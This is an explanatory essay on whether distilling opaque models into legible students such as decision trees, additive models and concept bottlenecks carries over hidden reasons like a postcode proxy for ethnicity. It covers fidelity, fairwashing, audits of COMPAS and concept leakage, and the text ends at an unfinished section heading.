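# Does distilling an opaque model into a legible one carry over hidden reasons?

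## Distillation, legible students and hidden reasons

Distillation trains one machine-learning model, the student, to reproduce the answers of another, the teacher. The idea goes back to 2006, when Buciluă and colleagues fitted a small model to the predictions of a large group of models, as *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) recounts. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave the technique its name and standard form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. They wanted to save computation, because a small model can give nearly the same answers as a big one while taking less computation to run.

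Some people distil a model to get a copy they can read. Biehler, Guermazi and Starck (2022), in *Using Knowledge Distillation to improve interpretable models in a retail banking context*, describe the situation at the French banking group BPCE. Regulators expect banks to understand their models and explain individual decisions, so banks lean towards simple models such as small decision trees. Distilling a neural network into a tree might keep some of the network's accuracy in a form an auditor can follow.

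It is then natural to read the tree to learn about the network. Whether that works depends on what distillation does to reasons nobody had found in the network. The tree might contain them in plain view, contain them where they are hard to find, or not contain them at all.

### How the student learns

The last layer of a classifier produces one number for each class, called a logit. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $q_i$:

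$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. It is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the probabilities. Suppose a teacher has to classify a photograph as a carrot, a garbage truck or a BMW, and produces the logits 10, 20 and 30. The classes come from Hinton and colleagues, and the logits are an example in Ba and Caruana's *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*

| | Carrot | Garbage truck | BMW |
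| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard label | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Teacher's probabilities, $T = 1$ | 0.000000002 | 0.00005 | 0.99995 |
| Teacher's probabilities, $T = 10$ | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |

Under the hard label, the carrot and the garbage truck are equally wrong, but the teacher's full probabilities, or soft outputs, make the truck about 22,000 times as likely as the carrot. This extra information about which classes resemble each other is usually called dark knowledge.

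At $T = 1$ the surplus is there but has almost no effect on training. The student minimises the cross-entropy $H(p,q) = -\sum_i p_i \log q_i$, which is smallest when its probabilities $q$ equal the teacher's $p$. If the student gets the BMW's probability right but swaps those of the other two classes, the loss at $T = 1$ rises by only about 0.0005, so training does little to correct the swap. At $T = 10$ the same swap raises the loss by about 0.15.

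The complete loss combines imitation of the teacher with the correct answers, where those exist:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\, T^2 H(p^{T}, q^{T}) + (1-\alpha)\, H(y, q^{1})$$

Here $p^T$ and $q^T$ are the teacher's and student's probabilities at temperature $T$, $q^1$ is the student's at temperature 1, $y$ is the hard label, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two loss terms. Hinton and colleagues recommend giving the hard labels a much lower weight. The gradients from the soft outputs shrink as $1/T^2$, so the factor $T^2$ compensates. After training, the student runs at temperature 1.

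For a single logit, the gradient of the cross-entropy with the soft outputs is $(q_i - p_i)/T$, so training pushes each of the student's probabilities $q_i$ towards the teacher's $p_i$. At very high temperatures, this is equivalent to matching the logits after subtracting their average for each example. Ba and Caruana train on the logits directly because the softmax discards information, which makes even soft outputs an incomplete record of what the teacher computed. For example, the logits −10, 0 and 10 give exactly the same probabilities as 10, 20 and 30 at every temperature.

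Not every student can use this loss. A decision tree has no logits, so Biehler and colleagues train the tree to predict the teacher's probabilities as plain numbers instead of predicting the labels. A student language model often gets only text the teacher wrote, so each word works like a hard label, without the probabilities of the other words.

### Three channels from teacher to student

Like the loss above, every kind of distillation uses the teacher's outputs on chosen inputs to pass information to the student. The inputs can be the teacher's training data or something else, and they don't need correct labels. The choice of inputs matters because a behaviour that none of them triggers affects the outputs indirectly at most.

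Internal activations, the numbers that a network's middle layers compute, are another channel. Ojha, Li and colleagues (2022), in *What Knowledge Gets Distilled in Knowledge Distillation?*, give the loss for a common method of this kind:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Hint}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert f_t - r(f_s) \rVert^2$$

where $f_t$ and $f_s$ are the teacher's and student's activations at some layer, and $r$ is a learned mapping that makes their sizes agree. This loss can teach the student a distinction that the teacher's middle layers register even if it barely moves the teacher's answers.

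A student can also share starting weights with its teacher, either because it begins training as a copy of the teacher or because both were trained from the same earlier model. Hinton and colleagues start some "specialist" networks from the weights of a general one and then alter those weights slightly. One kind of trait transfer requires shared starting weights, as a later section discusses.

A tree distilled from a neural network can learn only from the network's outputs, while a student with the teacher's architecture can learn through all three channels. The cases in the following sections differ in which channels are available, which limits how far a result from one case applies to another.

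### Two senses of legible

A model can be legible because people can follow its computation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes such models as "constrained in model form", for instance by using very few variables, because a person can keep only about seven things in mind at once.

Several kinds of student are designed to be legible. A decision tree applies a series of simple tests to each input to reach an answer. An additive model computes a separate contribution for each input feature and sums them. A concept bottleneck first predicts concepts that people have named, then computes its answer from those alone, although the concept layer can also carry information that the names do not cover. A prototype network compares parts of the input with typical examples from its training and adds up the similarities. A sparse transformer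 has the architecture of an ordinary language model with most of its connections removed, in the hope that what remains is small enough to trace.

All of these have interpretability built in. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) separates built-in interpretability from methods that explain a finished opaque model from outside. Distillation blurs that distinction somewhat, because a distilled tree's own decisions can be read directly, but its account of the network it came from is still an outside explanation and can be wrong.

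A model can also be legible because people can check what it writes. For example, developers train a prover to write solutions that a weaker model or a person can verify step by step. The network that writes the solution may still be opaque. A successful check shows that the solution is correct, which may be enough for an arithmetic problem.

Checking a model's written reasoning is less satisfying for a judgement call. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "unverbalized bias" for a factor that systematically shifts a model's decisions but that its written reasoning rarely or never cites as a justification. In one loan approval example, the model's reasoning treats the same debt-to-income ratio as disqualifying in one version of an application and tolerable in another, though the versions differ only in a sentence about the applicant's religion.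 A reader who saw the reasoning for either version alone could find nothing wrong with it.

### Hidden reasons and the four outcomes

A hidden reason is a feature or disposition that affects the teacher's outputs but that people inspecting the teacher have not found. "Hidden" does not imply that anyone concealed it on purpose. Whether a reason is hidden also depends on the inspection, since people with better tools can find reasons that others missed.

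The running example is a bank that uses a neural network to score loan applications. The network's dozens of inputs include the applicant's postcode but not their ethnicity. It gives lower scores to applications from certain postcodes where most residents belong to one ethnic minority, so postcode acts as a proxy for ethnicity. The bank's analysts have examined the network and missed this.

The bank is invented, but the mechanism is familiar. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) lists postcodes, surnames and occupations among the apparently neutral features that can carry the same information as a protected attribute. A VoxEU column on machine learning in credit markets says that a model could "triangulate" race by combining permitted variables such as income and credit score, though its writers judged this a minor factor in the American mortgage data they studied.

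In *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office (2025) alleged that a single variable in the lender Earnest's model, the average default rate at an applicant's college, made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be disadvantaged. It also alleged that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects.

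Now the bank distils its network into a legible student. Four things can happen to the postcode rule.

| Outcome | The student in the loan example | What an analyst reading the student finds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carried over visibly | A tree with a branch that rejects certain postcodes | The postcode rule |
| Carried over out of sight | A concept bottleneck whose "financial stability" score drops for those postcodes | A respectable-looking concept |
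| Replaced | A tree that rejects applicants from certain colleges, who mostly live in those postcodes | A rule about colleges, which the teacher does not use |
| Lost | A tree that uses income and debt alone | Nothing amiss, and correctly so for the student |

Only visible carry-over gives the analyst what she wanted. Replacement is awkward because she finds a reason that is true of the tree but false of the network. The college rule may also be a proxy for ethnicity, in which case she has found the right kind of problem but not the rule that causes it in the network. Losing the rule is good if the bank retires the network and uses the tree, but bad if the bank keeps the network in service and uses the tree as evidence that the network is sound.

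### Why fidelity cannot tell the outcomes apart

The standard measure of a copy is its fidelity, meaning how often its answers match the original's. *Fairwashing* (2019) defines it, for a teacher $b$, a copy $c$ and a set of inputs $X$, as the share of inputs on which the two agree:

$$F(b, c) = \frac{\#\{x \in X : b(x) = c(x)\}}{\#X}$$

where $\#$ stands for the number of inputs in a set. Nothing goes into this formula except answers. The tree with the postcode branch and the bottleneck with the postcode buried in its stability score can compute the very same function, and then both have a fidelity of 100%. They differ in whether a reader can find the postcode, and comparing answers does not measure that.

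A copy that replaces one feature with another can also agree with the original 100% of the time, as Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove in *How do I fool you?*. Suppose two features $x_1$ and $x_2$ are equal for everyone in the data. If the original answers yes when $x_2 \ge 0$ and the copy answers yes when $x_1 \ge 0$, they agree on every case, even though the copy never uses $x_2$. Real features are seldom perfectly correlated, but a second theorem in the paper relaxes this condition. Roughly, if the permitted features are enough to reconstruct the prohibited one, a readable copy can leave the prohibited one out and still agree closely with the original.

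A legible copy can also contain reasons that the original model did not use. Rudin points out that most models for predicting rearrest use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Because both correlate with race in the data, a fairly accurate copy could contain the rule "predict arrest because the person is black". The copy would reproduce the original's predictions but misstate how the original reached them, so in Rudin's terms it would not be faithful. Fidelity only concerns whether the predictions match.

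Losing a reason lowers a student's fidelity only slightly, and other errors can lower it more. Suppose the bank has 10,000 past applicants, 1,000 of them from the minority. The network approves 70% of the majority and 50% of the minority, and the whole gap consists of 200 people whom the postcode rule rejected. A student that loses the rule but copies everything else perfectly approves 70% of both groups, and its fidelity is 98%. A second student keeps the rule but, because it is a small tree, disagrees with the network on 300 unrelated applicants, so its fidelity is 97%. Anyone who picks the student with the higher fidelity will pick the one without the rule and miss the network's gap of 20 percentage points.

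*Fairwashing* is named after the deliberate version of this, in which a company presents a copy that agrees closely with its model but looks much fairer. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021) propose measuring this risk by computing how much unfairness varies among high-fidelity copies. If it varies widely, a high-fidelity copy is weak evidence of how fair the original is.

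Testing the students on different inputs helps to some extent. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity only relative to a stated distribution of inputs, which can differ from the one used to fit the copy. If the bank tests its students on applicants whose postcodes are not the usual ones for their colleges, the student with the college rule starts to disagree with the network. But someone has to choose those applicants, and they would probably do so only if they already suspected that the network uses the postcode.

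*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) examines when an open language model can explain a closed one, and proposes stricter tests in addition to agreement in outputs. One test removes a piece of the input and compares how far each model's log-odds (the logarithm of the odds it gives to one answer over the other) move. For the bank, that would mean deleting the postcode from each application. If the network's score shifts and the student's does not, the student has replaced the rule or lost it. If both shift alike, the rule has probably carried over, but someone has to inspect the student to find out whether it sits in a labelled branch or inside "financial stability", because the test cannot distinguish the two.

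## Decision trees and additive models trained to copy a black box

Decision trees and additive models should be the student models most likely to reveal a hidden reason, because anyone can read every rule they use. The evidence is mixed. Auditors have used such copies to show how a secret risk score treats particular groups, but critics have built equally readable copies that agree closely with an unfair model yet make it look fair.

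### Fitting the copy

Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, fit a tree to any black box (a model whose workings the user cannot see) as long as they can run it on inputs of their choice. An ordinary tree algorithm keeps dividing the same real data, so after a few splits each branch has few examples left to learn from. Their algorithm makes up new ones:

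1. Fit a probability distribution to the real inputs. They use a mixture of bell curves, and within each curve the features vary independently.
2. Start with a tree that is a single leaf.
3. For a leaf, draw new inputs that meet all the conditions on the path to it, such as "income below 30,000".
4. Run the black box on these inputs.
5. Split the leaf with the test that best separates the black box's answers, then repeat from step 3 until the tree reaches its size limit.

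The companion paper *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017) argues that this greedy order suits a human reader because it puts the more relevant features higher in the tree.

Made-up inputs also help the bank because the features vary independently within each bell curve, so some made-up applicants will have a postcode and a college that rarely go together in real life. If the tree can use both features, training it on these applicants helps distinguish which one the network responds to.

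However, the draw is random, and another draw can produce another tree. Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, calculate how many inputs it takes to make the choice between two candidate trees repeatable. Let $d$ be the difference between their average losses against the teacher, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of that difference from one input to the next. To keep the chance that a fresh draw reverses the ranking below $\alpha$, the number of inputs must satisfy

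$$n > \frac{2 Z_\alpha^2 \sigma^2}{d^2}$$

where $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% chance. Suppose one of the bank's candidate trees splits on postcode and the other on college. They disagree with each other on 10% of applicants, and their fidelities differ by half a percentage point. Then $\sigma^2$ is about 0.1, $d$ is 0.005, and the bank needs about 21,600 made-up applicants. If the fidelities differ by only a tenth of a point, it needs about 540,000. With far fewer, luck largely decides whether the analyst reads about postcodes or colleges.

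Trees are not the only choice. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, list several earlier tree students, including Frosst and Hinton's "soft decision tree" of 2017, but use additive students themselves:

$$\hat F(x) = h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

Each $h_i$ is a curve showing one feature's contribution across its whole range. The curves are fitted by running the teacher on a set of inputs, discarding any labels, and minimising the average squared difference between $\hat F(x)$ and the teacher's score or logit.

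One of their experiments comes close to revealing a hidden reason. They trained a neural network on data from pneumonia patients, with blood oxygen and respiration rate sorted into coarse bins. The student model was given only the original, continuous measurements, but its curves had steps at the bin edges, so someone who knew nothing about the binning could have inferred it from the graph.

Additive students can't represent effects that depend on a combination of features. Suppose the bank's network deducts 100 points from applicants who both rent and live in certain postcodes, and nothing from anyone else. If each condition holds for half of the applicants, independently of the other, the best additive copy deducts 50 points for renting and 50 for the postcode, then adds 25 to everyone. An analyst reading the copy would see that the postcode matters, but she would wrongly conclude that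 homeowners in those postcodes lose points. Adding a term for each pair of features fixes this, but leaves her with many more graphs to read.

### One student for the score, another for the outcome

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017), in *Distill-and-Compare*, audit risk scores that they cannot run on new inputs. All they have is a table of people with their features, the score each person received and what happened afterwards. They train two additive models on it. A mimic model learns to predict the score, and an outcome model learns to predict the actual event, such as a new offence. Because both use the same people, features and type of model, one can subtract their curves:

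$$h_i^{\text{mimic}}(x_i) - h_i^{\text{outcome}}(x_i)$$

If the difference is positive, the score adds more risk for that value of the feature than the outcomes support. Repeated training on different splits of the data gives a confidence interval for the difference.

Two of their tests used scores whose inputs were already known. One was a simple formula for the chance that New York police find a weapon on someone they stop. It gives 3 points for a suspicious object, 1 for the sight or sound of criminal activity and 1 for a bulge in the clothing. The mimic recovered exactly those weights and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

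The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used only eight. The mimic's curves for the remaining eight, including race and sex, were flat. The outcome model did find signal in those eight, so they could have shown up in the mimic if the score had used them.

Then they studied COMPAS, a proprietary score of an offender's risk of reoffending, using data that the news organisation ProPublica had obtained from a Florida county.

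| Feature | How COMPAS differs from the actual outcomes |
| --- | --- |
| Number of prior offences | Hardly at all |
| Race | Too much risk for African Americans, too little for Caucasians |
| Gender | Too much risk for women, too little for men |
| Age | Low risk at 18 and 19, where the outcomes suggest the highest; also differs above 70 |

This is about the best case for reading a hidden reason off a legible copy. Nobody had to choose gender or teenagers for testing in advance, whereas many audits test only one or two preselected features. The age findings rest on little data, since only 3% of the sample was between 18 and 20 and 0.5% was over 70. The outcomes are also an imperfect standard for comparison because, as Tan and colleagues point out, past discrimination against African Americans may have biased them.

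As in Rudin's example of rearrest models, the copy's curve for race may stand for another feature that COMPAS uses but the data lack, so it does not establish that COMPAS takes race as an input. Tan and colleagues still deliberately include race and gender among the copy's inputs, because leaving such a feature out spreads the bias over everything that correlates with it, where it is harder to find.

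There is evidence that COMPAS uses features missing from the data. On a scale of 1 to 10, the mimic's typical error was about 2 points, and a random forest (a large group of trees, much harder to read) did no better. Tan and colleagues also devised a test for missing features. If a score uses a missing feature that also predicts the outcome, the mimic and the outcome model should tend to make large errors on the same people. The correlation between the two models' errors was 0.10 to 0.13 for COMPAS and close to zero for the other three scores they audited. So I would trust the flat race curve for Chicago as evidence of what the score uses, but not the sloping one for COMPAS.

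### Readable copies of unfair models

*Distill-and-Compare* looks for the most faithful student. *Fairwashing* presents an algorithm, LaundryML, for someone with the opposite aim. It searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

where disagreement is the share of people on whom the list and the black box differ, and $K$ is the number of rules. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Raising $\beta$ buys a fairer-looking list with some fidelity. The black boxes were random forests, and the table gives the best copy that was at most half as unfair as the original.

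| | Income above $50,000 (gap by gender) | Reoffending (gap by race) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black box's unfairness | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Copy's unfairness | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Copy's fidelity | 90.8% | 74.8% |

A fidelity of 74.8% might make an auditor suspicious, but a copy can hide a gap at a much higher fidelity. If the smaller group makes up a share $p$ of the people, a copy can narrow the gap by $\Delta$ while disagreeing with the original on only a fraction $p\Delta$ of them. In the income data $\Delta$ is 0.072 and $p$ is at most one half, so a copy with enough rules could hide the same amount at a fidelity of 96.4% or more. Much of the lost fidelity comes from keeping the rule list short, which would also lower the fidelity of a list that hid nothing.

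The follow-up by Aïvodji and colleagues supports this. Using logistic regression, a simple weighted sum of features, they built copies less than half as unfair as the originals. Fidelity stayed above 92% on the income data, 96% on bank marketing, 90% on credit card defaults and 81% on reoffending. They also tested whether an auditor could catch such a copy by trying it on people it was not built for, or by comparing it with a different black box. Fidelity was about as high in both cases, so an auditor can't rely on a drop in fidelity to detect such a copy.

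Lakkaraju and Bastani tested how such copies affect readers' trust in the original model. They built a model for bail decisions that openly used race and gender, made three readable copies of it, and asked 41 law students whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it. Each student saw either the model itself or one of the copies.

| What the student saw | Fidelity | Share who trusted the model |
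| --- | --- | --- |
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| Copy with race, gender and relevant criminal history | 98.9% | 10% |
| Copy with none of these | 97.3% | 70% |
| Copy with relevant criminal history only | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row covers only about ten people, but the differences are very large. The students had also read a warning that the explanations were correlational, not causal. When six others could explore several explanations of the model, including ones organised by race and gender, only one trusted it.

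### When the student sees only a stand-in

In these experiments somebody hid the feature deliberately, but the same thing can happen by accident if the student's data never contained it. Suppose an analyst doesn't have applicants' postcodes but knows which college each applicant attended. For 90% of applicants, whether they attended one of certain local colleges matches whether they live in a postcode that the network penalises.

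Suppose a city lender, separate from the bank, has a similar network and 1,000 applicants whose finances are good enough for approval. The network rejects the 500 who live in the penalised postcodes. Among these residents, 450 attended the local colleges and 400 belong to the minority. Among the other 500 applicants, 50 attended those colleges and 50 belong to the minority. Within each group, college attendance does not depend on ethnicity.

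| | Fidelity | Minority applicants it rejects | Other applicants it rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network | – | 400 of 450 (89%) | 100 of 550 (18%) |
| Tree that uses college | 90% | 365 of 450 (81%) | 135 of 550 (25%) |
| Tree that uses finances only | 50% | None | None |

Training for fidelity selects the tree that uses college. The analyst reads "reject applicants from these colleges", and if she checks the tree's results by ethnicity, she finds a gap of 57 percentage points, compared with 71 for the network. But if she then deletes college from the network's inputs, the network's decisions stay the same, because it never used college.

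The same 90% match gives a different result for the bank in the earlier fidelity example. The bank's network rejects only 200 of 10,000 applicants for their postcode, so a tree that loses this rule still has a fidelity of 98%. Of those 200 applicants, 180 came from the colleges, but so did 680 of the 6,800 others with good enough finances. A tree that rejects people from those colleges therefore gets 700 applicants wrong and has a fidelity of 93%. Training favours the tree that has lost the rule, so the analyst sees only income and debt. A tree that reports rejection rates instead of yes or no can still show a trace of the rule. Among applicants with good enough finances, the rate is 21% for those from the colleges and 0.3% for the rest.

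The missing-feature test from *Distill-and-Compare* might not help her. It depends on the missing feature also predicting the outcome, so if postcode has no bearing on repayment, the two models' errors need not be correlated. The penalty is also hardest to defend in that case. She could learn more by checking the people on whom the tree and the network disagree. At the city lender, the two disagree on 100 people, and all 50 whom only the network rejects live in the penalised postcodes.

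Stand-ins also appear in careful work. *Interpretable AI with local distillation* (Craig, Huang and Panigrahi, 2026) fits a separate small linear student for each new case and explicitly allows the teacher to use images, text or measurements that the student lacks. On fuel economy data, the students' squared error was 5.59, close to the teacher's 5.25 and about half that of a single linear model. The students make the final predictions, so their coefficients correctly describe how each prediction was made, but they would be poor evidence of what information the teacher had taken from an image.

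### Side effects of a feature the student never saw

In the cases so far, the student has either found a substitute for the missing feature or lost the rule. Abbasi (2026), in *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers*, found that a teacher's reliance on a feature can also affect a student that has neither the feature nor a deliberate substitute. The models identify which of 102 web services produced a stretch of encrypted internet traffic. Abbasi planted an extra input that hinted at the right answer, training some teachers with a hint that was reliable either 90% or 100% of the time and others with a hint that was pure noise. The students learned from the teachers' soft outputs at temperature 4 and never received the extra input.

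Students of the shortcut-reliant teachers were more over-confident. Their calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was higher by 0.0086, or just under one percentage point. Their accuracy at naming services did not change and, contrary to Abbasi's prediction, they were slightly better at spotting traffic from unknown services. The shortcut probably raised the teachers' confidence, and the students learned to match it without having the information behind it.

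The effect is small, and it comes from six pairs of students. The students were small neural networks with about 101,000 parameters, not legible models. Abbasi did not test trees, but a tree fitted to a teacher's probabilities might pick up unwarranted certainty in the same way. If so, an analyst would find leaves with extreme probabilities and nothing in the tree to explain them.

Ojha and colleagues showed in 2022 that unfairness can also pass between neural networks. They trained a network to classify gender from photographs of faces, choosing the mix of races so that it was about equally accurate on each. When they had the same kind of network also imitate a teacher that did badly on one race, its overall accuracy rose, but it rose less for that race than for the others. Both networks were trained on the same photographs, so the new disparity came from the teacher's outputs.

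### Correcting inherited error

In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) analyse this kind of inheritance mathematically. By "bias" they mean systematic prediction error, whether or not it harms a particular group. A student that simply matches a teacher's outputs takes on the teacher's bias, and more data does not help. They prove that, for one family of models, a matching student's error stays above a constant however large the sample, when the teacher's bias is fixed and the student faces a different population from the teacher's.

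Their remedy is to have the teacher estimate the student's mistakes instead of supplying the answers:

1. Compute the current student's errors on labelled data.
2. Refit the teacher to predict those errors.
3. Use the refitted teacher to estimate the student's errors on the inputs that matter.
4. Correct the student's predictions by some fraction of those estimates, refit the student to the corrected values, and repeat.

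For example, a teacher might smooth so heavily that it captures only half of any pattern. A student trained to match it learns that half and stops there. Under the new scheme, a student that starts from nothing and applies each correction in full also learns half in the first round. The teacher then captures half of what is still missing, which brings the student to three quarters, then seven eighths, and so on. In the setting where matching fails, Yamamoto and Wainwright prove that their method reaches the best achievable rate of error, and their experiments on artificial data and shifted photographs agree with the theory.

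This could give the bank a better tree to lend with. If people in the penalised postcodes repay as well as anyone else, corrections based on the labelled data would tend to remove the penalty. If the labels reflect past discrimination, the method would learn that too. It also needs labelled data and a teacher that the bank can refit, and a bank with good labels could train a legible model on them directly. The tree is no use for inspecting the existing network, because it differs from the network in the places where the network is wrong.

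## Concept bottlenecks and the information that leaks through them

Trees and additive models are useful when each input feature already means something. They are little help with a photograph, because a rule about single pixels explains nothing. A concept bottleneck lets an analyst read named concepts, such as "black wings", instead of pixels. But a neural network computes the concept scores, and the analyst sees only each concept's name and score. The score may depend on much more than the name suggests.

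### From input to concepts to answer

The standard design dates from 2020 and comes from Koh and colleagues. A concept predictor $g$ turns the input $x$ into a score for each concept, and a label predictor $h$ turns those scores into an answer:

$$\hat c = g(x), \qquad \hat y = h(\hat c)$$

The label predictor is often a weighted sum, so anyone can see how much each concept counted. People can also correct a concept by hand and see how the answer changes. In an example from *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025), a radiologist marks a lesion that the model missed, which may change the diagnosis from benign to malignant.

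A hard bottleneck passes only a 0 or a 1 for each concept to the label predictor, while a soft one passes a probability, such as 0.83. Most published models are soft, because rounding throws away information and usually lowers accuracy.

Developers can train the two parts in three ways:

| Training | What the concept predictor learns from | What the label predictor learns from |
| --- | --- | --- |
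| Independent | True concepts | True concepts and the correct answers |
| Sequential | True concepts | The finished concept predictor's scores and the correct answers |
| Joint | True concepts and errors in the final answer | The concept predictor's current scores and the correct answers |

Joint training minimises a sum of two losses, $\mathcal{L}_y(h(g(x)), y) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c(g(x), c)$. If $\lambda$ is small, a concept score can drift from its intended meaning if that improves the final answer. Under independent training, the label predictor cannot learn to use such drift, because it is trained only on the true concepts.

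### Starting from an opaque model

Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so many developers freeze an existing network and add a concept layer. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes this "post-hoc" version. The method represents each concept in the frozen network's activation space, projects every input's activations onto the space these concepts span, and trains only the label predictor.

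"Label-free" bottlenecks get their concept names from a language model and their concept scores from CLIP, a model that rates how well a caption fits an image. Other methods use an algorithm to find features in the activations, then name them.

In all of these, the opaque network passes information to the student through its activations. The student often doesn't learn from the network's answers, because developers usually train the label predictor on the correct labels. If the bank built a bottleneck on its network's activations and trained it on repayment records, the activations could contain the postcode without it affecting the student's decisions. To learn the network's own rule from the student, the bank would have to train the label predictor on the network's scores.

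### Odd or even, from "is a 4" and "is a 5"

Leakage is information that passes through a concept layer even though the named concepts do not contain it. Earlier researchers blamed joint training and suggested training the concepts first. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that leakage occurs even when the concepts are trained first.

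They took images of handwritten digits, half odd and half even, and removed every 4 and 5. They trained a concept predictor for two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", without giving it any information about parity. Then they froze it and trained a second network to predict parity from the two probabilities. Both concepts are false for every image, so a network given the true concept labels could only guess, and would be right 50% of the time. The network given the predicted probabilities was right 69% of the time.

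The concept predictor was trained without any 4s or 5s, so it had only learned to give those two concepts low probabilities, but the probabilities still varied from image to image. The "is a 4" score had a correlation of −0.72 with the images' first principal component, the direction along which they vary most, and the "is a 5" score had a correlation of −0.67. In this data, that component alone predicts parity with 86% accuracy. The two scores therefore carried rough information about how the images looked, which was unrelated to the concepts they were named after.

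The mechanism is simple. A concept predictor usually ends by applying a sigmoid function to a weighted sum of its last hidden activations $z$, so

$$\log\frac{\hat c}{1-\hat c} = w\cdot z + b = \lVert w\rVert\, d$$

where $d$ is the distance from $z$ to the decision boundary, counted as negative on the "no" side. Rounding the probability to yes or no keeps only the sign of $d$. The probability itself keeps the distance, and with it information about where the input lies. This is the same surplus that makes a teacher's soft outputs so useful to a student. In a concept layer it is a nuisance.

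With enough concepts, almost everything gets through. Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the named concepts with meaningless ones, each recording which side of a random plane an image fell on, and again predicted whether a digit was even:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes/no values | Accuracy from probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

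A similar network that received the pixels directly reached 99%. The middle column shows that hard concepts leak information too. Each random plane divides the data in two, so knowing which side of many planes an image falls on narrows down which image it is.

### A concept nobody named

Another experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues is closer to the bank's problem, because it leaves out a concept the answer depends on. They generated three independent numbers for each example, and the task was to predict whether at least two were positive. The natural concepts are whether the first, second and third numbers are positive. They trained a soft bottleneck jointly with only the first two concepts.

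The true values of those two concepts determine the answer when they agree, which is half the time. Otherwise, the answer depends entirely on the third number. The best possible AUC (the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) using only those two values is therefore 0.875. An ordinary network trained on the two true concepts reached exactly that, while the bottleneck reached 0.999.

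The scores for the other two concepts also encoded the third. Either score alone predicted it with an AUC of about 0.75, where a score that encoded only its own concept would give 0.5. The hidden reason carried over because training rewarded accuracy but provided no separate score for the third concept.

Adding a third, unlabelled unit to hold the missing concept did not help much. The unit did not reliably pick up the concept, and the two named scores still predicted it with AUCs of 0.68 and 0.69. A different method that forces concept scores to be uncorrelated also failed, because uncorrelated numbers can still depend on each other. Raising $\lambda$ far enough kept the scores closer to their meanings, but accuracy then dropped sharply.

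### Measuring the leak

Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, define leakage as the information that soft concepts $\hat c$ give about the answer $y$ once the hard concepts $c$ are known:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y\mid c) - H(y\mid \hat c, c)$$

$H$ is entropy, the remaining uncertainty in bits. A yes-or-no question has an entropy of 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and 0 when the answer is certain.

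Suppose the bank's bottleneck has a single concept, "financial stability", and is meant to match the network's decisions. An accountant judges 100 of 200 applicants stable. The bottleneck's scores, when rounded, match all 200 of the accountant's judgments, but among the stable applicants it gives lower scores to most people from the penalised postcodes.

| Accountant's verdict | Bottleneck's score | Network approves | Network rejects |
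| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | 0.9 | 45 | 5 |
| Stable | 0.7 | 5 | 45 |
| Not stable | 0.1 | 0 | 100 |

Given only the verdict, the network's decision is equally likely to go either way for the stable half of applicants and certain for the rest, so $H(y\mid c)$ is 0.5 bits. Given the score as well, the likelier decision for a stable applicant has probability 0.9, which leaves an entropy of 0.47 bits. Stable applicants are half the total, so $H(y\mid\hat c,c)$ is 0.23 bits, and the leakage is 0.27 bits per applicant. A hard bottleneck could match the network on at most 75% of these applicants. The soft one reaches 95% by approving anyone who scores above 0.8, and an analyst would read that rule as a slightly strict standard of financial stability.

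The formula measures how much information leaks, but not what that information is. The same 0.27 bits could come from small differences in income that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't record.

Ragkousis and Parbhoo's method shows the analyst where to look for leaked information. It first fits a decision tree to the hard concepts, then uses the soft scores to split the tree's leaves further. Any split that improves the prediction must be using leaked information, and its information gain estimates how much. In the bank's case, the tree would split the "stable" leaf at a score of 0.8, and the analyst could compare the people on either side.

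Leakage is harder to estimate directly when there are many concepts. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the scores, and take the difference between their average losses. On artificial data, the estimate mostly fell when they built in less leakage, as it should. But it also depended on the type of classifier and was sometimes negative, which true leakage can't be. I would use it to compare two bottlenecks, but I wouldn't take an estimate near zero as proof that nothing leaks.

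### Letting the teacher choose the concepts

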